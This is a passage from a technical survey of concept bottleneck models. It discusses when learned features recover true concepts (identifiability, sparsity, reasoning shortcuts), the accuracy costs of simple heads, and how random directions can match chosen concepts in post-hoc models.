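
Another way to repair the proof is to keep two label values and restrict the functions instead. A piecewise-linear function follows one linear rule in each of several regions, and the rules agree where regions meet. If the true function f\* and the decoder are both piecewise-linear, so is the function g that links the features to the factors.

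The false statement then becomes true. In two neighbouring regions, the two linear rules must reproduce the same normal density, so after rescaling to a standard normal distribution they can differ only by a rotation or a reflection. They must also agree along the whole boundary between the regions, so they are either identical or mirror images of each other. A mirror image would fold the space along the boundary and send two different points to the same place, which is impossible because g is one-to-one. The rules are therefore identical, g is linear, and the rest of CLAP's proof works.

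CLAP's decoder nearly meets this requirement, because its layers are piecewise linear up to the output. The assumption about nature is harder to meet, since nothing suggests that the shapes of a patient's organs affect the pixels of an x-ray in a piecewise-linear way. The guarantee is also fragile. A piecewise-linear function with many small regions can approximate the scrambling function F as closely as one likes, so a model can fit the data almost perfectly and still be far from the true factors.

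### Concepts that belong to some classes and not others

Sparsity offers a different kind of evidence about which features are the true factors. Suppose one task depends only on heart shape and another only on lung shape. Each task's head needs only one feature if the features are the true factors, but needs both if the features are the factors' sum and difference. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* relies on this effect across many tasks. The counterexample has only one task, which depends on both factors, so this effect cannot distinguish the true factors from their sum and difference.

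Zheng and colleagues (2025) use the links between classes and concepts in a similar way. For example, sharks are linked to "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", and turtles to "shell" and "ocean". A learned feature that mixed sleek bodies with shells would need links to both animals. The theorem applies to models that match the distribution of images for every class and have no more links than the true model.

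The main condition, *structural diversity*, requires that for each concept that depends on the class, there is a group of classes that have no link to that concept but together have links to all the others. Under this and some technical conditions, the model recovers every class-dependent concept up to order and an invertible transformation of each. A recovered "heart size" might therefore decrease as true heart size increases, or be stretched unevenly, but it would not contain lung shape. The function f\* can be any smooth invertible function. The model recovers the concepts that don't depend on the class only as a group.

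This condition differs sharply from the one in CLAP's theorem, which requires a single change of label to affect every core factor. This condition fails for the two-factor counterexample, because both factors depend on the only label. It also fails for dog breeds that all share the features "barks" and "furry", as Zheng and colleagues point out. Their weaker result for such cases is that, for any two classes, the concepts that belong to only one of them can be separated from those of the other, even if the shared concepts remain mixed.

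One technical condition is hard to interpret because the proof uses derivatives of the concepts with respect to the class variables, as if an animal could become slightly more of a shark. On artificial data that met the conditions, the learned concepts correlated more strongly with the true ones than on data without the required structure. On real images nobody knows the true concepts, so the evidence is visual. For pictures of pullovers, individual features appeared to change sleeve length, torso length and shoulder width. In some datasets, certain concepts stayed entangled.

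### Labels for the concepts themselves

The most direct fix is to ask people for the values of the concepts. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane, 2025) studies how few such labels are enough. It starts from features that another method has already recovered, except that their order is unknown and each may have been transformed separately. The remaining task is to match each feature to its concept and learn how to convert one into the other.

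For each concept, they fit a regression on all the features at once, with a penalty that pushes the weights of irrelevant features to zero. They then match the concept to the feature with the largest weights. In the simplest case, each concept is a rescaled feature plus normal noise with standard deviation σ. With d features, n labelled examples and an allowed failure probability δ, they set the strength of the penalty to at least

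λ = (8σ/√n) · √(1 + √(8 log(d/δ)) + 8 log(d/δ))

The match is guaranteed to be right if the true weight is larger than 2cλ, where c depends on how strongly the features are correlated. With ten features, noise a tenth as large as the true weight, and correlations of at most 0.036, c is about 4.4, and about 2,500 labelled examples guarantee that all ten matches are right with probability 95%. Doubling the noise quadruples the number of examples this guarantee requires, because λ shrinks with the square root of that number. Adding more features barely changes it.

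In this simplest case, the guarantee requires the correlation between any two features to be below 1/14, or about 0.07. That is a severe limit for a method meant to handle concepts that depend on one another. Fokkema and colleagues report that in experiments the method works well with few labels, even when the features are not fully separated. They also have a version for arbitrary invertible transformations, but its guarantee holds only as the number of labels grows without limit.

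Matching features to concepts does not undo a scrambling such as F, because no single feature then determines heart shape. It can reveal the scrambling, though, if people label the heart shapes of enough patients to show that no single feature predicts them well. One could then train a model to predict heart shape from both features together, but this amounts to an ordinary concept bottleneck model, which needs labelled concepts.

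### What ordinary classification training recovers

Several recent results concern networks with no decoder, trained only to predict labels. In *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) assume that the hidden factors form a point on a sphere, and that each point determines one image, without noise. They also assume that the points of each class cluster around a centre, equally tightly for every class, and that there are many centres, well spread out. Under these assumptions, they prove that if a network with a linear head reaches the lowest possible log loss, its features are a linear function of the true factors.

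Under these assumptions, the logarithm of the ratio between two class probabilities is a weighted sum of the factors. The linear head must produce the same value using a weighted sum of the features. Setting the two sums equal gives an equation for each pair of classes, and with enough classes, there are enough equations to solve for all the features in terms of the factors.

In simulations with five factors and 100 classes, a linear function of the features explained 99.8% of the variance of the true factors. This fell to 82.1% with 20 factors, and to 65.5% with five factors when each class formed a much tighter cluster. Reizinger and colleagues also trained networks to recognise object categories in MPI3D. A linear function of these networks' features predicted the object's horizontal position with a correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.28 from the raw pixels. The theorem does not explain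 this result, because it covers factors that affect the label, and an object's position does not affect its category.

In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) work out how many features such a network needs. They assume that the logarithms of the class probabilities are linear in the factors, apart from a shared constant. The *effective dimension* is the number of independent weighted sums of the factors that affect the label. If the network has at least that many features, the part of its representation that the head uses is linear in the factors. With fewer features, the best representation is generally nonlinear. In simulations with an effective dimension of eight, nonlinear encoders fitted better than linear ones with fewer than eight features, and both fitted almost perfectly with eight or more.

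This also explains why classification alone cannot identify the true factors in the two-factor example. The logarithm of the ratio of the class probabilities in that example is L plus a constant, where L is a combination of the squared factors. Training a classifier on two labels can recover only L, and F does not change L.

Linear recovery still allows the learned features to be any linear mixture of the concepts. Zhou and Klindt give two sets of conditions under which individual factors can be recovered. One set requires the factors to be non-negative and to follow exponential distributions within each class. It also requires the network to have exactly as many features as factors, all of them non-negative. Among equally accurate networks, training must choose the one with the smallest average squared features at a fixed variance.

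These conditions discourage mixing because adding factors together gives a feature a larger average square at the same variance. An exponential variable has a mean equal to its standard deviation, so a feature with variance 1 that copies one factor has a mean of 1 and an average square of 2. An equal mixture of two independent factors with the same total variance has a mean of 1.41 and an average square of 3. A difference between two factors would have a smaller average square than either the copy or the mixture, but it could be negative, so the non-negativity condition rules it out. In simulations, individual factors appeared only when both the factors and the features were non-negative, and training took longer to reach them.

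The other set of conditions allows more factors than features, as long as few factors are active at once. If at most k factors are nonzero for any input, the difference between two inputs has at most 2k nonzero factors. If every nonzero difference of this kind changes the features, then inputs with different factors have different features, and one can in principle work out the active factors from the features. This assumes that we know how the features combine the factors. In practice, this must also be learned, with a method such as a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds the features from a few active components.

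### Right labels from wrong concepts

When concepts take a few distinct values, a model can also get every label right with the wrong concepts. Suppose a model reads two handwritten digits, and its head adds the values it read to decide whether the sum is odd. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* that this model can be perfectly accurate while reading every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1.

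This is a *reasoning shortcut*, which *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) defines as a model that fits the labels as well as possible but does not recover the true distribution of the concepts. The networks of van Krieken and colleagues, which sometimes swapped 0 and 1, had also learned reasoning shortcuts.

Shortcuts can be extremely common. If the model reads each digit the same way in both positions, it can assign each even digit to any of the five even values and each odd digit to any of the five odd values. It can also do the reverse and read every even digit as odd and every odd digit as even. That makes

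2 × 5¹⁰ = 19,531,250

readings that always give the right label, and only one of them is correct. More labelled sums cannot narrow them down. Labelling a single image of each digit is enough to break the tie, according to *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, provided that the model treats other images of the same digit alike.

If the model also learns its head, the concepts and the head can both be wrong. In an example from Bortolotti and colleagues, the training pairs of digits are even–even, odd–odd and odd–even, but never even–odd. A model can encode each digit as 1 if it is odd and 0 if it is even, then subtract the second number from the first. This gives the right answer for every training pair, but it gives −1 for an even–odd pair, which is wrong.

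Bortolotti and colleagues assume that the image determines the concepts and the concepts determine the label. They count the shortcuts for such tasks and prove that, under further conditions, a model must learn the true concepts and the right head, up to the order of the concepts and an invertible transformation of each. In their experiments, existing methods often failed to meet these conditions, even with several remedies combined.

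The missing pairs show that new data can sometimes expose wrong concepts through wrong labels. This cannot happen with the scrambled version of CLAP. F never changes L, so the scrambled version's probabilities equal those of the correct model for every image, however unusual. Only checking the features themselves could reveal the problem, for example by comparing them with labelled concepts or by correcting one and seeing whether the prediction changes as it should.

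## Simple predictors and limited data

Even a model that has found the right concepts must predict from them using a head simple enough for people to follow, fitted to a limited number of examples. Its excess error has three parts, which are the error from information lost by the representation, the error from restricting the head to simple rules, and the *estimation error* from fitting to limited data. More data can reduce only the estimation error, which also tends to be smaller when training has fewer classifiers to choose from. An unrestricted network loses no information and can represent very complicated rules, but it may have a large estimation error. A concept model can therefore be more accurate than the network if its reduction in estimation error is larger than the error added by its representation and simple head.

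### The linear head in CLAP

CLAP's theorem assumes that the best head is one of the simple heads. Taeb and colleagues used a linear head in their experiments because it performed well on all their datasets. But the theorem also assumes that the label changes the variance of every core factor, and under that assumption a linear head cannot be the best.

Take two labels, and suppose that factor i has mean μ_i0 and variance d_i0 under label 0, and mean μ_i1 and variance d_i1 under label 1. The factors are normal and independent within each label, so the log-odds are a sum over factors:

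log[P(Y = 1 | z)/P(Y = 0 | z)] = constant + Σ_i (a_i z_i² + b_i z_i)

a_i = ½(1/d_i0 − 1/d_i1), b_i = μ_i1/d_i1 − μ_i0/d_i0

The coefficient a_i is zero only if the two variances are equal. When they differ, a linear head cannot output the true posterior because it has no squared terms. It also cannot make the best decision for every input, unless the same label is always best. The best decision could change across a flat boundary only if the quadratic were a linear function times a factor that never changes sign. That factor would have to be constant, so the quadratic would have no squared terms.

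In the two-factor example from the previous section, healthy patients follow N(0, I) and sick patients N(0, diag(2, 3)). If the groups are equally common, the best rule predicts disease when

z₁²/4 + z₂²/3 > ½ log 6 ≈ 0.896

This rule flags everyone outside an ellipse. It is wrong for 21.5% of healthy patients and 46.3% of sick ones, so its error rate is 33.9%. A linear rule can flag only the patients on one side of a line. The best linear rule uses only the second factor, whose variance changes more, and predicts disease when z₂ is above 1.284. It flags 10% of healthy patients and misses 77% of sick ones, for an error rate of 43.5%. The simple head raises the error rate by almost 10 percentage points, even though the concepts are exactly right.

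Training with log loss, as CLAP does, would give an even worse linear head. Both groups are symmetric around zero, so reversing the sign of both weights leaves the average log loss unchanged. Log loss is also convex in the weights, so the midpoint between the two settings, which is zero, is at least as good as either. The best linear head under log loss therefore gives both factors zero weight, assigns every patient a 50% chance of disease, and is wrong half the time. The example is extreme because the groups have equal means. If the disease also shifted the means, a linear head could use the shift, but it would still miss the information in the variances.

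A linear head would be exact if the variances were the same under every label. But as the previous section explained, labels that change only the means cannot separate the concepts from their mixtures. So with a linear head, CLAP's accuracy guarantee needs the variances to be the same under every label, while its method of identifying concepts needs them to differ.

The conflict disappears if the head may also use the square of each factor. Such a head can match the log-odds above exactly, and it is still easy to read because each concept's contribution depends on that concept alone. For a patient with heart shape 2 and lung shape 0, the contributions are 1 and 0. Subtracting 0.896 from their sum gives log-odds of 0.104, or a 53% chance of disease. Taeb and colleagues give additive models, such as this one, as an example of simplicity.

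Even this head may not be exact for the chest x-rays, because the formula compares two complete combinations of the 14 diseases. The probability of a single disease is a sum over all the combinations that include it, so its log-odds are generally not quadratic.

### When a restricted class is more accurate

In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) analyse the trade-off without defining interpretability. They start with a set H of classifiers and assume that somebody has judged some of them interpretable. Training searches either all of H or only the interpretable subset H_I, and picks the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on m examples.

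Restricting the choice to H_I may raise the lowest achievable true error and can't lower it, but it may also reduce the estimation error. In either set, the chosen classifier makes no more training mistakes than the truly best one. Its true error can be higher than the best one's only if its training error is too low or the best one's is too high. The estimation error is therefore at most twice the largest gap, over the whole set, between a classifier's training error and its true error.

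With probability at least 1 − δ, that largest gap is at most of order

√((V + log(1/δ))/m)

where V is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that classifiers in the set can label in every possible way. For ten yes-or-no concepts, V is 1,024 if the head may be any rule, since there are 1,024 combinations, but only 11 if the head must be linear.

If m is far larger than the VC dimension of H, both estimation errors are small, and the restriction either lowers accuracy or makes no difference. With less data, the restriction raises accuracy if it reduces the estimation error by more than it raises the lowest achievable error. But the benefit may be small, because a large set of classifiers can behave like a much smaller one on the inputs that occur.

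Dziugaite and colleagues point out an exception that favours the larger set. If a set contains a nearly perfect classifier, the bound can shrink like V/m instead of √(V/m). Suppose H has a VC dimension of 1,000 and contains such a classifier, while H_I has a VC dimension of 100 and does not. With 100,000 examples, and ignoring constants, the bound is 0.01 for H and 0.03 for H_I, so the smaller set has the weaker guarantee.

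Their analysis also requires that H_I not depend on the training examples. CLAP learns its concepts and its head from the same images, so the relevant set contains every combination of encoder and head that training could produce. A head with only 11 weights does little to shrink that set, because the encoder is a whole neural network. A concept model can reduce estimation error much more if its concepts come from elsewhere, such as human labels or a model trained on other data.

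A readable rule can also be hard to find. One example is a rule with three "and" groups joined by "or", such as "predict disease if A and B are present, or C is present and D is absent, or E and F are present". No efficient algorithm can reliably learn an accurate rule of this form unless RP and NP, two classes of computational problems that most researchers believe are different, are equal. Any such rule can be rewritten as a long list of conditions that must all hold, each with the form "u or v or w". An efficient algorithm can learn this list, but with 20 concepts there are 64,000 possible conditions. The list can be just as accurate, but few people could read it.

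### Error bounds for concept models

Several papers apply similar reasoning to concept models. Galliamov and colleagues derive an upper bound on the true error that is lower with their information penalty than without it, provided the penalty is weak enough. This does not prove that their models are more accurate, because a model with a lower upper bound can still have a higher error. According to *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025), a different constraint improves the bound if it reduces the complexity term by more than it raises the training error, but lower complexity alone does not guarantee better accuracy.

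*Bayesian Generalization Error in Linear Neural Networks with Concept Bottleneck Structure* (Hayashi and Sawada, 2023) calculates the error itself for networks with three linear layers. In an ordinary network of this kind, many settings of the weights give the same function. Concept labels remove this freedom by fixing the values of the middle layer. Hayashi and Sawada show that this greatly changes the error on new data, while predicting the concepts as extra outputs does not. A follow-up, *Upper Bound of Bayesian Generalization Error in Partial Concept Bottleneck Model (CBM)* (2024), proves that partial concept models have a lower error on new data than full ones. Both results are for linear networks and average over all plausible weights, so we can infer little from them about an image network trained in the usual way.

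### Fewer examples for knees, but not for birds

Koh and colleagues compared concept models with ordinary networks both in theory and in experiments. In the theory, the input has d independent, normally distributed entries. Each of k concepts is a weighted sum of them plus noise with variance σ_C², and the label is a weighted sum of the concepts plus noise with variance σ_Y². One method estimates the two steps separately by least squares, using the true concept values. The other predicts the label directly from the input. As the number of examples grows, the ratio of their excess squared errors is at most

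((k/d)·σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

With 100 inputs, 10 concepts and a tenth as much noise in each concept as in the label, the ratio is at most 0.18. Since both excess errors shrink in proportion to 1/n, the concept model needs at most about 18% as many examples for the same accuracy. If the concepts are as noisy as the label, it needs up to 55% as many. However, the proof gives the concept model two separate sets of n examples, one for each step. In this setting the concepts are complete and every relationship is linear, so the excess error comes only from estimation.

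Their experiments from 2020 used knee x-rays, with arthritis graded from 0 to 3, and photographs of 200 bird species:

| Model | Knees: root mean squared error | Birds: error rate |
|---|---|---|
| concept model, parts trained independently | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| concept model, trained in sequence | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| concept model, trained jointly | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| same network, trained without concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |
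| ordinary network with no bottleneck | 0.443 | 17.3% |
| ordinary network that also predicts the concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% |

Narrowing a layer without training it on concepts made almost no difference on either task. Concept labels helped even without a bottleneck, and they accounted for most of the improvement over the ordinary network on the knee task. Part of the concept models' advantage on that task therefore comes from having more information about each training image.

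On the knee x-ray task, the sequential model matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the training data, or roughly 5,300 x-rays. On the bird task, the joint model slightly outperformed the ordinary network when data were scarce, but not with the full dataset.

The knee task suited concept models unusually well, because radiologists use the ten concepts directly when they assign the grade. The concept labels also depended on the grade, because radiologists had recorded most of the concepts only for patients who had reached a certain grade in at least one knee, and the dataset's users set those concepts to zero for everyone else.

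Koh and colleagues started with 18 knee concepts and dropped eight, including cysts, that were absent from at least 95% of the training x-rays. These concepts had too few positive examples to learn from, and including them made the predicted grades less accurate. In principle, extra concepts can only add information, so the drop in accuracy must have come from estimation or from how the model used them.

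They also replaced the three-layer head in the knee model with a linear one. Accuracy stayed about the same, but correcting the model's concepts helped less than before. One explanation is that mistakes in the predicted concepts had hidden the linear head's limits until the concepts were corrected.

Concept models can also do better when the training data are misleading. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, giving each species one kind of background in training and shuffling the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network's error rate was 62.7%, and the joint concept model's was 48.2%. Many species share a concept such as wing colour, so each concept appeared against many backgrounds in training and was less closely tied to any one of them.

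More recent results still depend heavily on the task. In 2026, Galliamov and colleagues found a gap of 14 points on the birds but only 0.7 points on the animal photographs in AwA2, where their best concept model reached 88.6% accuracy.

### How many concepts to use

A longer list of concepts leaves out less information but gives the head more weights to fit. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2024), in *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets*, study this tradeoff for models built on CLIP, a network that matches images with text. CLIP turns an image into a list of d numbers, x. Each concept score is a weighted sum of these numbers, and they assume the label is another weighted sum, ω·x, without noise. The baseline fits all d weights to n examples by least squares, while the concept model fits only k weights, one per concept score.

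The *misspecification* ε is the squared length of the part of ω that no combination of the concepts can reproduce. If x has no preferred direction and n is at most d, the baseline's expected squared error is

R_baseline = (1 − n/d)·‖ω‖²

Their theorem gives the concept model's error as

R_concept = [1 − n(d − k)/((d + 2)(d − 1))]·R_baseline + n·[1/d + (d − n)/((d + 2)(d − 1))]·ε

According to this formula, the concept model wins when

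ε·[(d + 2)(d − 1)/d + d − n] < (d − k)·R_baseline

The formula is wrong for the method described. Suppose d = 2, there is one concept, and the label is exactly proportional to it, so ε = 0. A single example then determines the concept's weight, so the error is zero, but the formula gives ⅜·‖ω‖². The proof assumes that fitting the concept scores gives the same weights as fitting all d numbers and then discarding the part of the solution that the concepts cannot reproduce. The formula is correct for the second method, which is usually worse.

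For normally distributed inputs, the error calculation that Koh and colleagues use for ordinary least squares gives the right answer. The part of the label that the concepts miss acts as independent noise with variance ε, so for n > k + 1

R_concept = ε·(n − 1)/(n − k − 1)

The table compares the two formulas for d = 500 and k = 20. It shows how much of ‖ω‖² the concepts can miss before the concept model loses to the baseline:

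| Training examples | Published formula | Correct formula |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 43% | 64% |
| 400 | 16% | 19% |

Both formulas give concept models an advantage when data are scarce, and the correct formula gives them a larger one. With 500 examples, the baseline recovers ω exactly because the labels contain no noise, so the concept model can at best match the baseline.

The correct formula also implies that adding a concept lowers the expected error if it reduces ε by a fraction of more than 1/(n − k − 1). With 20 concepts already on the list, this threshold is 11% of ε for 30 examples, 1.3% for 100 and 0.1% for 1,000.

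Concepts can make ε small without being meaningful. *VLG-CBM* (2024) bounds the average squared error of the best linear head when the concepts are random directions. For k concepts in d dimensions, the bound is proportional to 1 − k/d, so in 500 dimensions, 20 random concepts are nearly useless, but 500 lose nothing. High accuracy with a long list of concepts is therefore weak evidence that the concepts' meanings matter.

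In experiments on CIFAR-10, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar asked GPT-4 for concepts such as "floppy ears" and selected sets of 20, 30 and 50. They trained linear heads on 40 to 10,000 images. Smaller sets did better with few images and larger sets with many, consistent with both formulas. But they selected the concepts by measuring errors on CIFAR-10's training set, apparently using far more than 40 labelled images. The comparison with the baseline therefore probably overstates how well concept models do when labels are truly scarce.

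### The argument from many good models

Restricting the choice to interpretable models loses little or no accuracy if one of the near-best models is interpretable. Fazelpour (2024) makes this point in *Disciplining Deliberation* and warns against assuming that interpretability must reduce accuracy. It is harder to show that such a model exists without first finding it.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) argue in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* that if the set of models nearly as accurate as the best one, which they call the *Rashomon set*, is large, it probably contains a simple model. In a toy example, a classifier predicts disease when a test result exceeds some threshold between 0 and 1, and a threshold is simple if it is a multiple of 0.1. If every threshold from 0.42 to 0.55 is nearly optimal, then the simple threshold 0.5 is too. More generally, any interval of nearly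 optimal thresholds longer than 0.1 must contain a simple one.

The argument requires that the Rashomon set contain a whole region of similar models, and that simple models be spread densely enough that every region of that size contains one. Having many good models is not enough if they all lie far from any simple one. When both conditions hold, a simple model can come close to the best accuracy in the larger class, and because it comes from a smaller class, it also has a better guarantee on new data.

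The Rashomon set is hard to measure directly for most kinds of model. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends a rule of thumb from the same line of work, which is to train several very different methods, such as random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. If they perform about equally well, the set is probably large.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) extends the argument to noisy data. Noise makes complicated models overfit, so analysts choose a simpler class. In a simpler class, a larger fraction of models tends to be good, because making a class more complex adds bad models faster than good ones. The paper supports this with calculations for decision trees and linear models on 19 datasets. A large fraction of good models suggests that even simpler models might do well.

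The argument is harder to apply to concept models. A short decision tree over a patient's age and blood pressure is simple and readable, but a simple function of pixels is usually neither accurate nor readable. So the simple class would have to consist of image classifiers that use a given list of concepts, and nothing ensures that these are spread densely among all image classifiers. If the list omits something that often decides the label, every classifier in the class may be far from the best, even if many good classifiers exist outside it.

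## Concept models built to match an existing classifier

Another way to build an accurate concept model is to convert a network that is already accurate. The goal is then to predict as well as that network, which may be less accurate than the Bayes classifier. Anyone can check the conversion by comparing the concept model's predictions with the network's, but a concept model that matches the network faithfully also repeats its mistakes.

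In the four-x-ray example, suppose a trained network predicts disease whenever sign B is present, so its error rate is 35%. A concept model that uses only sign B makes the same predictions, so it fully meets the new standard, but its error rate is 12.5 percentage points above the Bayes error of 22.5%. A model that uses only sign A reaches the Bayes error, but its predictions differ from the network's on the half of the x-rays that show exactly one of the signs.

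Matching a network's accuracy is a weaker requirement than matching its predictions. If a copy disagrees with the network on 2% of inputs, their error rates differ by at most 2 percentage points. But two classifiers can have the same error rate while making mistakes on different inputs.

### Converting a network without changing its predictions

Wang, Popel and Sulam (2025), in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Zero Performance Loss*, convert an off-the-shelf network into a concept bottleneck model by using an invertible map from the network's internal features to a concept space. Each prediction becomes a weighted sum of concepts, and people can intervene by changing a concept's value.

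The algebra is simplest when the map is a matrix. Let v be the list of d features that enters the network's last layer. That layer is usually linear, so the class scores are Wv + b. If the concept scores are s = Mv, and M is invertible, then

Wv + b = (WM⁻¹)s + b

A linear head with weights WM⁻¹ therefore gives the network's own class scores for every image, tested or not. The proof uses no data and no assumption about where the images come from. When someone corrects concept j, each unit of increase adds column j of WM⁻¹ to the class scores.

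Invertibility alone doesn't make the scores meaningful. Infinitely many matrices satisfy the equation, and most produce scores that nobody could name, so we need a second requirement to choose among them. For example, we could fit each score to a text-and-image model's rating of how well the concept's name suits the image, as Oikarinen and colleagues do in their label-free model. Making the scores match their names can conflict with keeping the network's predictions. If the true values of the named concepts don't determine those predictions, a model that keeps the predictions must carry the missing information in its scores, which is called leakage.

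On several benchmarks, Wang and colleagues found that their model was more accurate than other concept models and about as explainable. The higher accuracy is unsurprising, because a converted network keeps its accuracy by construction, while other methods usually lose some. Explainability had to be measured, because the algebra would be the same if people couldn't interpret the concepts. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also converts trained classifiers while preserving their performance. The method needs no labelled images and was tested on more than 40 classifiers.

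An invertible matrix requires as many concepts as features, and common image networks have 512 or 2,048 features. Preserving a particular network's predictions takes far fewer numbers. With K classes, the K − 1 differences between class scores are enough, but they explain as little as a concept that repeats the label.

### Why keeping the accuracy is cheap

Suppose a network has two features and chooses class 1 when v₁ is larger than v₂. Take two arbitrary combinations of the features,

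s₁ = 2v₁ + v₂ and s₂ = v₁ + v₂

and call them "striped" and "floppy ears". Since v₁ − v₂ = 2s₁ − 3s₂, the rule "choose class 1 if twice the striped score exceeds three times the floppy-ears score" makes the same prediction as the network for every image. It reads like an explanation, although the names have nothing to do with the scores.

The same thing happens with any number of features. Let s = Pv, where P has k rows, one for each concept. If P has rank d, which requires k ≥ d, one can recover the features from the scores:

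v = (PᵀP)⁻¹Pᵀs

Any weighted sum of the features is then a weighted sum of the scores, and the reverse is true by definition. Linear heads on the scores can therefore represent the same classifiers as linear heads on the features. If P has at least d rows drawn at random from a normal distribution, d of them are linearly independent with probability one. Random directions thus allow the same best accuracy as carefully chosen concepts, so high accuracy with d or more concepts is not evidence that the concepts are meaningful.

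The bound from *VLG-CBM* in the previous section applies when there are fewer than d random directions. Its factor 1 − k/d arises because projecting any fixed weight vector onto a random k-dimensional subspace keeps, on average, a fraction k/d of its squared length.

Real features may need fewer directions. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that m random directions are enough to recover the features exactly if the features lie in an m-dimensional subspace. For example, if 500 features all lie in a 40-dimensional subspace, 40 random directions are enough. The proof also allows an invertible function such as tanh to distort each score, provided that the head undoes it. They argue that something similar holds for features on a curved surface, but the head then has to be more flexible.

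In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) describe the same weakness differently. Many recent models compute concept scores with one linear layer and labels from those scores with a second, which is equivalent to using a single linear layer. They conclude that such a model's behaviour does not depend on its concepts. This is true when the first layer has full rank. With only five concepts, the two layers still combine into one, but the concepts restrict which linear layer it can be.

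All of this applies to the best available head. A trained head may perform worse, and limited data or a penalty on large weights can make some sets of directions work better than others.

### Random words in place of concepts

Experiments support the rank argument. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) classified the bird photographs using CLIP. Each concept score was the similarity between CLIP's 512-number description of an image and its description of a phrase. The phrases were either visual features listed by GPT-3 or one to five random English words. With 512 phrases, the random words did as well as the GPT-3 features. Cutting the number to 256 lowered accuracy only slightly, but at 64 the accuracy of the random words dropped sharply.

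Yan and colleagues conjecture that random phrases work because their CLIP embeddings are nearly orthogonal, although linear independence is enough for the rank argument. Similar phrases, such as "red wings" and "yellow wings", did better than random ones in small sets but lost information when there were many.

A model can still be accurate with a short list of phrases if one searches for the right phrases. Yan and colleagues trained a small set of vectors to distinguish the bird species, then replaced each vector with the nearest phrase from GPT-3's list. The model classified 60.3% of the birds correctly with 32 phrases, compared with 65.2% with 312.

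Tapli and colleagues used meaningless strings of letters and terms from Roman law as concepts for ImageNet100, a set of everyday photographs in 100 classes. Linear concept models were still more than 85% accurate. The researchers then added a nonlinear step to the computation of the concept scores, and accuracy was about 25 points lower with random strings than with relevant concepts. They take this gap as a sign that the model really uses its concepts. But relevant concepts gave 85.5% accuracy, so random strings still gave roughly 60%, compared with 1% for guessing. Part of the drop may also occur because a linear head cannot undo a nonlinear step.

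Their nonlinear model also learns to imitate an existing classifier, a linear layer trained directly on the image features. Imitation raised the model's accuracy from 82.3% to 85.5%, but the existing classifier reached 91.3%.

Schmalwasser and colleagues devised a more direct test of meaning. They used artificial pictures of single objects that vary in shape, colour and texture, where the right rule for turning concepts into one of 36 classes is known. They compared each model's trained head with a fixed head that applies this rule. If the scores mean what their names suggest, the fixed head should work too. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

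| Source of the concept labels | Trained head | Fixed head |
|---|---|---|
| true labels, same kind of picture | 100 | 100 |
| true labels, very different pictures | 100 | 21 |
| CLIP | 99 | 54 |
| an object detector, Grounding DINO | 100 | 4 |

The trained heads' results showed almost no sign of the problem. In the last row, the fixed head did barely better than chance (about 3%). When the researchers instead flipped a quarter of the true concept labels at random, the fixed head was still 98% accurate, because random errors largely cancel during training. The detector's errors, however, were systematic. It was trained on natural photographs and often missed concepts in drawings of plain geometric shapes.

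### Cutting the number of concepts

The rank argument suggests limiting the number of concepts, since a few random directions cannot recover the features. *VLG-CBM* proposes counting how many concepts have a nonzero weight for each class, on average, and comparing models at a count of five. Its own model learns concepts from Grounding DINO's labels. At five concepts per class, the accuracies in per cent were:

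| Dataset and image network | Random directions | Label-free model | *VLG-CBM* |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.5 | 56.5 | 65.7 |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0 | 52.9 | 59.7 |
| Birds, CLIP | 25.4 | 31.4 | 60.4 |
| Birds, ResNet-18 | 68.9 | 53.5 | 75.8 |

In the first four rows, chosen concepts clearly beat random directions. In the last row, random directions beat the label-free model by 15 points. ResNet-18 had already been trained on these bird species, so its features probably separate the species so well that a few arbitrary combinations of features can classify them well. A low count is therefore a weaker test when the features come from a network trained for the same task.

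The count also depends on how a model shares concepts among classes. The random layer for the birds had 512 directions, and each species could use a different five of them. The method of Yan and colleagues uses the same concepts for every class, so it had only five for all 200 species, and its accuracy was 3.6%.

A small number of concepts can also succeed because the class labels leak into the concept labels used for training. When *VLG-CBM* prepares its training data, it runs the detector only on the concepts listed for the bird's own species. A concept listed for only one species can therefore get a positive label only in photographs of that species, whatever the concept is called. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) replaced every concept name with nonsense such as "bird pizza" and showed examples in which the model still identified the species from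 one or two concepts.

*Concept Flow Models* (2026) limits concepts by arranging them in a hierarchy, with separate concepts at each branching point. With random concepts on CIFAR-10, the hierarchy was 75% accurate, less than an ordinary model with the same total number of concepts. Guessing would be 10% accurate, so the hierarchy reduces the model's ability to predict from random concepts but doesn't remove it.

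### A short list chosen with a teacher's help

In *ANYBOTTLE*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) try to match an existing classifier, called the teacher, using as few concepts as possible. The teacher is a small network on top of frozen image features. The candidate concepts are the 8,192 unnamed components of a sparse autoencoder trained on those features.

The method adds concepts one by one. It first fits the teacher's outputs as a weighted sum of the concepts chosen so far and finds the images with the largest errors. On those images, it looks for patches that matter to the teacher's prediction but not to the concept model's. Among the candidates active in those patches, it picks the one with the highest score

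‖c_jᵀR‖ / ‖c_j‖

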